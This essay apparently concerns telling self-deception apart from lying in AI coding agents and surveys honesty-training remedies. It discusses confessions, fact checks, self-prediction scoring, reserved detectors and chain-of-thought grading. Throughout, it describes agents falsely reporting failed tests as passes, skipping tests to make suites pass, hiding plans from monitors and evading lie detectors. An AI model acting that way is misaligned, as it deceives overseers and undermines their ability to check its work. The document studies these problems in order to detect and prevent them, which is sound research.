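When the agent thinks it is judging another agent, its mistakes in both directions nearly cancel out, so it counts almost the right number of passes. It counts 54 too many when it judges itself. The logs are the same in both cases, so the difference can't be due to some logs being harder to read. At least 40 times, the agent recognised a failure when it thought the log was another agent's but called it a pass when judging the log as its own.

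This asymmetry shows that the agent had enough evidence to judge those 40 runs correctly and was able to use it. The test results show which judgements were correct, so they also rule out the possibility that the agent is accurate about itself and merely harsh on others. This pattern comes close to meeting Mele's conditions for self-deception.

But those conditions include a false belief, and the agent may not have one. An agent that lies to get a good score would produce the same table, because it has a reason to misreport its own failures but none to misreport another agent's.

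### Whether reports moved away from the facts during training

Developers usually save copies of a model at several points during training. They can test copies from before and after honesty training on the same records and compare their values of $B$. If $B$ rises, the later copy has become more flattering about itself. A third copy, given the same extra training without the penalty for detected lies, would help show whether the penalty caused the rise.

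Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged work they had actually produced, which complicates the comparison between the earlier and later copies. The later copy may not recognise the earlier copy's work as its own, and would then seem more impartial than it is. Each copy should therefore judge records of both its own work and the other's.

A fall in $B$ can also hide a rise in sincere falsehoods. Suppose the earlier copy reported 60 of 200 failures as passes, and 50 of those reports were lies and 10 were sincere falsehoods. Training cuts the lies to 5 but raises the sincere falsehoods to 35. The developer sees false reports fall by a third, from 60 to 40, and has no reason to suspect that the sincere ones have more than tripled. If $B$ rose, the developer would know that something had gone wrong, but not whether the agent had learned to lie better or to believe its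 false reports.

### Whether the agent acts on the claim

A person who says the ice is safe but walks around the pond probably doesn't believe it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes actions that contradict a speaker's assertions as the most convincing evidence of an intent to deceive. In an ordinary conversation a model produces only words, and if two of its statements conflict, it may be unclear which one it believes. Coding agents also take actions, so there are more opportunities to see whether what they do contradicts what they say.

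In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) illustrates why actions can reveal a false belief. Suppose someone who always dresses too warmly tries to correct this by setting the thermometer to read five degrees too high. One night it shows 35°F when the temperature is really 30°F, and the potted plants left outside freeze. Changing the rule about when to put on a sweater would not have harmed the plants. Like the altered thermometer, a false belief distorts every decision that relies on it, while a lie, like the altered rule, changes the report without affecting the agent's other decisions.

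To use this, the developer can let the agent choose between building on its code at once and rerunning the tests first. Suppose rerunning them costs the agent 1 point, and building on broken code costs it 10. If the agent thinks the code is broken with probability $\pi$, rerunning the tests is worthwhile when

$$10\pi > 1$$

which means whenever it thinks the chance is above 10%. An agent that believes its report will usually go ahead. An agent that knows the report is false will rerun the tests, or quietly repair the code.

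In the invented example, the agent reported 254 passes, of which 194 were true and 60 were false. Suppose it reruns the tests after 19 of the true reports, or about 10%. If it also reruns them after 6 of the false reports, or 10%, it is treating both kinds alike, as a sincere agent would. If it reruns them after 48 of the false reports, or 80%, it can evidently tell which reports are false. Comparing the two rates also accounts for an agent that is cautious about everything.

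The comparison works only if the agent cares about losing the points. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda explain that we can infer a belief from an action only if we know what the person wanted. Hunger or fear is usually a safe guess for animals, but it is unclear what to guess for language models. An agent that doesn't mind broken code will never rerun the tests, so it will look sincere even when it is lying. The developer should therefore check that the same agent reruns tests or makes repairs after openly reporting a failure.

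A clever liar could also pass by acting as if its report were true, especially if it suspects it is being tested and has little to lose. An agent that holds the false belief only while it reports will rerun the tests, as a liar would. Even so, checking whether the agent acts on its claim is the only one of the four detection tests on which a liar and a sincere believer should usually differ. The other three measure how far the agent's statements depart from the facts, which may be the same for both.

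### Whether the truth survives inside the model

An agent that reports a failed test run as a pass and then reruns the tests must have kept some information about the failure. The agent may have lied, or the information may have guided its decision to rerun the tests without reaching the process that wrote the report, much as people's skin responded to recordings of their own voices even when they failed to identify the voices as their own. In the second case, researchers might be able to find the accurate information by examining the model's internal activity.

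Whether researchers should expect to find an accurate representation alongside the false one depends on what self-deception is. Pinker says it requires both, and that the part of the mind with the accurate representation controls what the other part learns. In his account, the inaccurate representation impresses other people, and the accurate one keeps the whole person in touch with reality. He asks whether there was any evidence, in one experiment where people had an inflated image of their own appearance, that an accurate image was registered somewhere in the brain.

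Von Hippel and Trivers don't require a self-deceiver to hold an accurate copy of the information, since a person who stops looking for evidence at a convenient moment never acquires one. Trivers later left the matter open. He defined self-deception as keeping true information out of consciousness, with that information held in the unconscious "if held at all" (quoted in Kurzban's 2012 review of Trivers's book *The Folly of Fools*).

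This disagreement affects what an internal search could find in the coding agent. If the agent reran only the tests that were likely to pass, it never saw the later failures, so its internal activity contains no record of them. If it saw four failures and blamed a faulty test environment, it probably still represents the failures but not the fact that its code was wrong, so a search could recover only the failures. A search is most promising if the agent saw the failures but lost track of them while writing its report, because the information was there and may still be.

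Researchers could look for a false self-belief by training a probe on the agent's internal activity as it reads logs with known results, then applying the probe while the agent writes its report. This depends on the model representing failures consistently. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda imagine a model that is only an enormous table of stored answers. Some of the answers might be deceptive, but nothing inside the model would distinguish them from the rest. They also give a more realistic example, a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack although no part of it represents that attack, because it chooses each move by a general search. A model could likewise habitually overrate itself without any internal signal that corresponds to the habit. A specific fact, such as which test failed, seems more likely to be represented consistently.

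Finding a trace is not enough, because a log full of the word "failed" will affect the model's activity however the model interprets it. Researchers would also have to alter the trace and check that this changes the agent's later work. Even then, they couldn't be sure whether the agent had lied or had deceived itself in Pinker's sense, because an accurate representation is present in both cases. If they found no trace, the agent might be sincere, or the information might survive in a form the probe can't read. The second possibility is more serious if the developer used a similar probe to penalise lies during training, since the agent may have learned to avoid the forms that such a probe can read.

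The 40 failures that the agent recognised in another agent's records don't settle the matter either. They show that the agent can work out the truth when it reads the log afresh, but not that it still had the truth in mind when it made its original report.

### Varying the facts and the benefit

Researchers can also test a self-report without deciding what the model believes. In a footnote to their definition of AI lies, Evans and colleagues propose asking how a statement would change across many slightly different situations, including some where the facts are different and others where the speaker or its developer had known different things beforehand. A false statement counts as a lie, in their broad sense, if it depends heavily on what benefits the speaker and only slightly on the facts.

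For the coding agent, a developer could vary whether the tests passed and which report earned a reward. The developer might reverse the usual reward by rewarding the agent for finding faults.

| What happened | Report that brings a reward | Statement that follows the facts | Statement that follows the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | "Passed" | "Passed" | "Passed" |
| Tests passed | "Failed" | "Passed" | "Failed" |
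| Tests failed | "Passed" | "Failed" | "Passed" |
| Tests failed | "Failed" | "Failed" | "Failed" |

Only the two middle rows distinguish an agent whose reports depend on the facts from one whose reports depend on the benefit. Under normal conditions, a report of success always brings the reward, so an agent whose work mostly succeeds will look accurate in either case.

The method works without a theory of belief because it uses only what happened, what earned a reward and what the agent said. Someone who doubts that models have beliefs can still run it and accept the result. A liar and a sincere self-deceiver will both fail, so a developer can use the result to decide whether to rely on the agent's reports, but not to determine which of the two the agent is. Evans and colleagues say that weak versions of the same pattern occur in people with self-serving biases, who may not be lying. They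 widened their definition because AI systems might show the pattern much more strongly.

Changing the reward in the prompt may not be enough to detect a false self-belief. If training has given the agent a settled belief that it works carefully, it will probably keep saying so even in a conversation where modesty is rewarded. Its statement would then seem unrelated to reward, even though rewards during training produced it. The developer would need to train separate copies under different rewards and compare what they say about equally good work. This is much more expensive, but it tests whether the reward shaped the belief.

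### Where nobody can check the facts

Researchers can measure the direction of errors, or how far reports moved during training, only if they know which reports are false. But no log records the agent's real reason for skipping the four tests.

Without knowing the facts, a developer can compare how an agent judges a record presented as its own with how it judges the same record presented as another agent's. Khullar and colleagues could measure changes in risk ratings even where they had no independent measure of how risky the actions were. The developer could likewise ask the agent why it skipped the tests, then present the same record as another agent's work and ask why the other agent skipped them. If it answers "they were out of date" about itself and "to make the suite pass" about the other, its explanations depend on whose conduct it is explaining. But without the facts, the developer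 can't tell which explanation is wrong. The agent might also have information about its own reasons that it lacks about another's.

Varying the facts and the benefit can recover some of the missing evidence. The developer could run the agent many times, making the failing tests really out of date in half the runs and, separately, offering a bonus for finishing quickly in half. If the agent skips tests whenever there is a bonus, whether or not they are out of date, the bonus is the better explanation. If it still always says the tests were out of date, many of its explanations must be false. Snyder, Kleck and colleagues used similar reasoning when they found that people avoided sitting beside a disabled person more often if a choice of films gave them an excuse. Such a result applies to the runs as a whole and can't show that the explanation of any particular run was false.

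An agent's actions are least useful for testing whether it believes its explanation of its own behaviour, because it rarely has to risk anything on that explanation. A developer could ask it to bet part of its score on whether it will skip tests that are up to date the next time there is a bonus. An agent that believes its false explanation should bet that it won't, and lose, while one that knows the explanation is false has a reason to bet that it will. Losing the bet isn't proof of self-deception, since a model that is bad at predicting its own behaviour would also lose, so the developer would have to check whether its wrong predictions were mostly flattering. The bet also works only where the developer can recreate the situation and see what the agent does. It can't test a claim about how the agent would behave in a situation nobody can stage, such as one where it had far more power than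 it has now.

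## How honesty training could avoid rewarding false self-beliefs

The argument that honesty training favours self-deception depends on all of its premises, so it fails if developers make any one of them false. They could penalise false statements whether or not the agent believes them. They could also reward an admission as highly as a denial, test the agent's predictions about itself so that false self-beliefs lower its reward, or stop using the lie detector to calculate rewards. None of these changes would prevent every false self-belief.

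### Judging statements by the evidence

To address strategic delusion, Evans and colleagues propose judging an AI's statements without asking what it believes. Banning all falsehoods would be unworkable because enforcers don't always know what is false. It would also be unfair to penalise a system when all the information it had suggested its statement was true. Their standard is therefore to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as such.

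An assessor would consider what information the system had, how well current AI can understand the subject, and how much certainty people expect in that field, but not why the system made the statement. If the coding agent's log shows four skipped tests, "Yes, all tests pass" is negligent whether the agent lied, misread the log or deceived itself. The same answer would be false but not negligent if the log showed 200 passes because of an undiscovered fault in the testing software.

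Checking reports against the facts makes the penalty independent of whether the agent believes them. In the payoff model, this means raising the chance of such a check until honesty has the highest payoff. Checking the facts also allows a safer way to forgive honest mistakes than reducing the penalty for every sincere falsehood. If a developer forgives only the errors that the evidence didn't reveal, the agent has no reason to believe its own false reports, because changing a belief doesn't change the log.

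The agent could still benefit from avoiding unfavorable evidence. If it reruns only the tests that are likely to pass, its log contains no failures and its false report seems excusable. The assessor would have to count evidence that the agent could easily have collected, as well as the evidence it did collect.

The standard also works when one agent leaves the skipped tests out of its summary and another sincerely reports success. Evans and colleagues suggest that the company that built most of the system could still be accountable if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

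The standard is much weaker where nobody knows the facts. Suppose the agent says it skipped the tests because they were out of date, and the assessor, who can't observe its reasons, thinks there is a 15% chance that this is false. If any chance below 20% is acceptable, so is the explanation. About 15 in a hundred such explanations would be false, and all of those might flatter the agent, but none would count as negligent. Evans and colleagues do allow that a claim that is more likely true than false could still be unacceptable if the system sounded much surer than it should have. This would push the agent to say "probably", which is an improvement, but it wouldn't correct the belief.

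Assessors also make mistakes, and an agent that sincerely shares their mistakes will score better than one that recognizes them. If an assessor compares an agent with other AI systems of its time, and all of them overrate their own work, the assessor might conclude that none of them could have done better. It would be fairer to compare the agent with a model that reads the same log in a new conversation, since Khullar and colleagues found that models judged code patches more accurately in a new conversation.

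The standard covers falsehoods and almost always allows silence, so an agent could comply by not mentioning the tests it skipped. Evans and colleagues propose asking follow-up questions in these cases, such as whether a trusted third party would judge the earlier statement misleading. A truthful but evasive agent would have to say yes, while a self-deceived agent would sincerely say no but give the assessor another false statement to check.

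### Rewarding admissions as highly as denials

A developer who can't check everything could instead give the agent a reason to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The researchers trained the model to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer.

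After completing its answer, the model receives a new instruction to write the confession. It must list the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and report any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, and the model isn't penalized for anything it admits. The coding agent could therefore receive a high reward for "Yes, all tests pass", then a further reward for admitting that it skipped four of them.

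ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers also used separate examples to train the model to do tasks and to confess, and that the model practised confessing 25% of the time.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, but its answer still labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)", as if it had counted them. In its confession, where it had nothing to gain from this flattering self-report, the model wrote that it had failed to meet the requirement and that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

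Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke instructions, so it probably understates how often the model fails to confess a violation. If half of the answers broke an instruction, the model would have concealed or missed 8.8% of its violations, and if only a tenth did, 44%. Since the tests were meant to induce violations, 8.8% is probably closer.

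OpenAI got a more impressive result when it deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions, so that the model could fool it in either. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which appeared to improve while their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures, apparently because confessing satisfied the judge more easily than inventing a second false account.

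### Whether missed confessions are lies or mistakes

OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, saying that either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. ML Safety Newsletter attributes every observed miss to confusion rather than malicious concealment.

This is reassuring about scheming but less so about self-deception, because a self-deceived agent also fails to realise that it has done anything wrong. An agent that misread an ambiguous instruction and an agent that has come to regard its shortcuts as legitimate would both sincerely deny wrongdoing. Attributing the misses to confusion therefore rules out lying but doesn't explain why the model was confused.

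The direction of a model's errors would help separate the two explanations. A model that is merely confused should sometimes confess to violations it didn't commit, so if a model mostly errs by denying real violations, confusion is a less convincing explanation.

Self-deception would also weaken the main reason for expecting confessions to be honest. OpenAI's method doesn't need labels showing whether the model broke an instruction. The judge rewards a structured account, backed by evidence, of what the model believes it did. OpenAI thinks this works because telling the truth is generally easier than constructing a coherent false story that satisfies the judge. But an agent that already believes the false story doesn't have to construct it, and can sincerely cite the clean final test run and explain why it thought the skipped tests were irrelevant.

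Honesty fine-tuning has the same limit. Wang and colleagues describe the ideal method as a "truth serum" that makes a model truthful to the best of its own knowledge, but even that wouldn't give the model self-knowledge it lacks.

Confessions may still discourage self-deception by making the truth worth keeping. In the payoff model, $a$ is the gain from a flattering report, $c$ is the cost of a false belief, and a lie detector imposes a penalty $L$ with probability $p$. Let $C$ be the reward for an accurate confession, and $d$ the chance that the judge notices a false one, which then earns nothing. Leaving out checks against the facts, which affect both equally, the payoffs for an agent that overclaims are

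$$\text{Knowing overclaim, then confession}: \ a - pL + C$$

$$\text{Sincere overclaim, then denial}: \ a - c + (1-d)C$$

The sincere overclaim pays better only when

$$pL > c + dC$$

If developers don't penalise lies in the main answer, $pL$ is zero and the agent does better by keeping its true belief, because it will need that belief for the confession. But suppose they also use a lie detector on the answer, with the earlier values of $p = 0.5$, $L = 4$ and $c = 0.3$. If $C$ is 1 and the judge catches half of all false confessions, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.8, so the sincere overclaim earns more reward. Adding the rewards is a simplification, since training applies them to different text, but both adjust the same weights. A developer who uses confessions should therefore be wary of also training against a lie detector.

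OpenAI acknowledges that confessions don't stop the agent from overclaiming in its main answer. They reveal misbehaviour so that developers can respond. If developers start penalising the conduct that the model confesses, they create pressure on the model to stop admitting that conduct, or to stop recognising it. The experiment was also small by OpenAI's standards.

### Scoring an agent's predictions about itself

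Fact checks and confessions don't work well for motives because an agent can misunderstand why it did something without that affecting its work. Developers could penalise the misunderstanding by asking the agent to predict its own behaviour and scoring the prediction against what it then does. The argument that honesty training favours self-deception assumes that false self-beliefs do little damage elsewhere, and that assumption would no longer hold.

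For example, the agent could predict whether it will skip up-to-date tests when there is a bonus for finishing quickly, and the developer could run that situation many times. Let $r$ be the agent's stated chance of skipping the tests, and $s$ the share of runs in which it actually skips them. A standard way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between $r$ and the outcome, counting a skip as 1 and no skip as 0. The average penalty is then

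$$(r - s)^2 + s(1 - s)$$

The first part penalizes the agent for misjudging itself and is zero when $r = s$. An agent that skips the tests in 40% of runs but predicts 5% has an average penalty of about 0.36. If it predicted 40%, the penalty would be 0.24.

The remaining 0.24 comes from the agent's inconsistency, which it can eliminate by either never skipping the tests or always skipping them. The scoring therefore puts pressure on the agent's conduct as well as its self-knowledge, unless the developer prevents the score from changing how the agent does its work. That is hard to guarantee when the same weights produce both the work and the agent's statements about itself.

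In *Strangers to Themselves*, for instance, training models to predict their tendency to agree made the predictions much more accurate but also changed the tendency. Such a change could be welcome. If an agent says it never skips up-to-date tests, and then stops skipping them to make the prediction come true, its belief is no longer false. But the agent may improve only in the situations that developers score, and keep making the same prediction in situations where it is still false.

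That experiment and *Looking Inward* support the idea that models can learn to predict their own conduct. They don't show that such training would remove a flattering self-belief that another reward had produced. In training, the two incentives could simply settle on a compromise. Suppose each percentage point that the agent takes off its predicted chance of skipping tests also makes raters like it slightly more. If $b$ is the strength of that preference and $w$ the weight on accurate prediction, the highest-scoring prediction is

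$$r = s - \frac{b}{2w}$$

With $b = 0.2$ and $w = 1$, an agent that skips the tests 40% of the time does best by predicting that it will skip them 30% of the time. To get rid of this flattering error, the developer has to remove the raters' preference or give accuracy much more weight.

An agent could also predict its own behavior perfectly and still be wrong about its reasons. Many people know that they are usually late and sincerely blame the traffic. The agent might learn that it skips tests whenever there is a bonus, but say it does so because tasks with bonuses tend to be urgent. Further trials could vary the bonus and the urgency separately, though each new explanation would need another trial.

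Accuracy learned from predictions might also not carry over to the agent's ordinary self-reports. Training could teach it to forecast its behavior accurately when a question looks like a scored prediction, while it still calls itself careful everywhere else. Developers would need to test its self-descriptions in settings unlike those used in training.

### Keeping checks out of the reward

A measure becomes less useful as a check once training rewards a model for doing well on it. Before training, a lie detector's signal may be a good guide to whether the model disbelieves what it says. Training then reinforces any change that lowers the signal. The signal falls if the model lies less, but also if it hides its disbelief or stops disbelieving its false claims, and a lower signal doesn't show which happened.

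Suppose the coding agent originally tells 100 lies in 1,000 reports, and a detector flags 80 of them. After the agent is trained against the detector, the detector flags only 4 reports. The developer also has a second detector and a set of fact checks that never influenced the training. Assume both detectors catch 80% of lies unless the agent has learned to evade them, and neither flags honest statements.

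| What happened during training | Flags from the detector used in training | Flags from the reserved detector | False reports found by the reserved fact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped telling 95 of the lies | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The agent learned to hide its disbelief from the first detector | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| The agent came to believe 95 of the false reports | 4 | 4 | 100 |

The second detector exposes the hidden lies, which is why Cundy and Gleave recommend a separate monitor. But it can't distinguish an agent that has become honest from one that has come to believe its false reports. The developer also has to reserve some facts to tell them apart. Even this leaves some uncertainty, because an agent that learned to evade both detectors would look just like the self-deceived one.

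A developer could go further and keep the lie detector out of the reward entirely. Lies would then bring no penalty, so the agent would gain nothing by believing its false reports. It would probably tell more lies, but the detector should remain better at finding them than if it had been part of the reward. The developer could then fix the tasks that reward lying or decide not to release the model.

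Even a reserved check can become a target if the developer uses it repeatedly. Suppose a self-deceived version of the agent has a 10% chance of passing the check by luck. If the developer trains ten such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. This pressure is much weaker than that of thousands of training updates, but the developer would still need fresh facts for the final test.

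### OpenAI's rule about written reasoning

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is the evidence developers most often try to protect in this way. A coding agent might write that it will skip four tests to make the suite pass, then tell the user the tests were out of date. If the system that calculates its reward could read that plan and penalized it, the agent would learn to leave such plans out of its reasoning.

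This could also produce a false self-belief in a simple way. When the agent later explains its decision, its earlier reasoning is some of the best evidence it has about its motives. If it has learned to write only respectable reasons, it may read them back and sincerely repeat them, even though they hid its real motive. No experiment has shown this.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) sets out guidelines for the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. OpenAI wants developers to document the safety of a training run before they continue it, ideally with a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This keeps one source of evidence about misconduct out of the score,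 but under the guidelines, developers should still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

OpenAI said in September that it was building towards safety cases. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced them. It also reported that OpenAI evaluates, during training and before release, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

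Developers have already broken such a rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses several OpenAI models whose graders could read the chain of thought during part of the models' training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. At Anthropic, a similar error exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Claude models.

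OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' rewards, and its overall measure of how easy the models were to monitor stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer thought this removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the error. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a troubling goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only there, the pressure would affect about 15 attempts in every million. The overall measures could easily miss pressure this rare, but it might still teach the model never to mention the goal. The reviewer roughly estimated a 3% chance that the training had suppressed such statements. An agent's remarks about its real motives could be similarly rare.

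Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it, either. Redwood Research points out that rewarding a model's final answers can also change its reasoning, and that new models may inherit bad habits when they train on older models' outputs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Lower prediction error in early training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down. These are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the paper predicts that monitoring written reasoning will become harder as models advance.

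### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ most in which self-reports they can reach.

| Remedy | Self-reports it covers | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise negligent falsehoods | Claims that the available evidence can support or refute | Independent checks and competent judges | A good argument, but no direct test on false self-beliefs |
| Reward confessions separately | Broken instructions and shortcuts that the model recognises | A second output and a judge to score it | One limited experiment with encouraging results |
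| Score self-predictions | Conduct in situations that developers can stage | Many repeated trials | More accurate predictions, with changes in the conduct itself |
| Keep some checks out of the reward | Whatever the reserved checks can measure | A lost training signal, and care to keep the checks separate | Strong reasons, but mostly indirect evidence |

The best place to start with reports about finished work is to check them against the facts. Rerunning a test suite takes a developer little effort, and the result doesn't depend on any theory of what the agent believes. Confessions also take fairly little effort to obtain, and they can reveal shortcuts that the developer didn't know to look for. They have the best experimental support of the four, though that support mostly concerns things the model already knew.

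Reports about motives need the more demanding methods. Self-prediction can turn some of these reports into claims that a developer can test, but it has the weakest evidence of correcting false self-beliefs. It might instead change the agent's conduct or teach it a new way to answer. Developers could study its effects on a small model before relying on it.

The methods also rely on the same evidence, and using it for one can make it unusable for another. A staged situation used to train the agent to predict itself is no longer an independent test of its self-knowledge, and the agent can no longer confess safely if a confession leads to a penalty. Developers therefore have to decide before training which facts to use for correcting the agent and which to save for testing whether the correction worked. Facts about motives are the hardest to collect, so developers will have the fewest of these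 to divide between the two uses.
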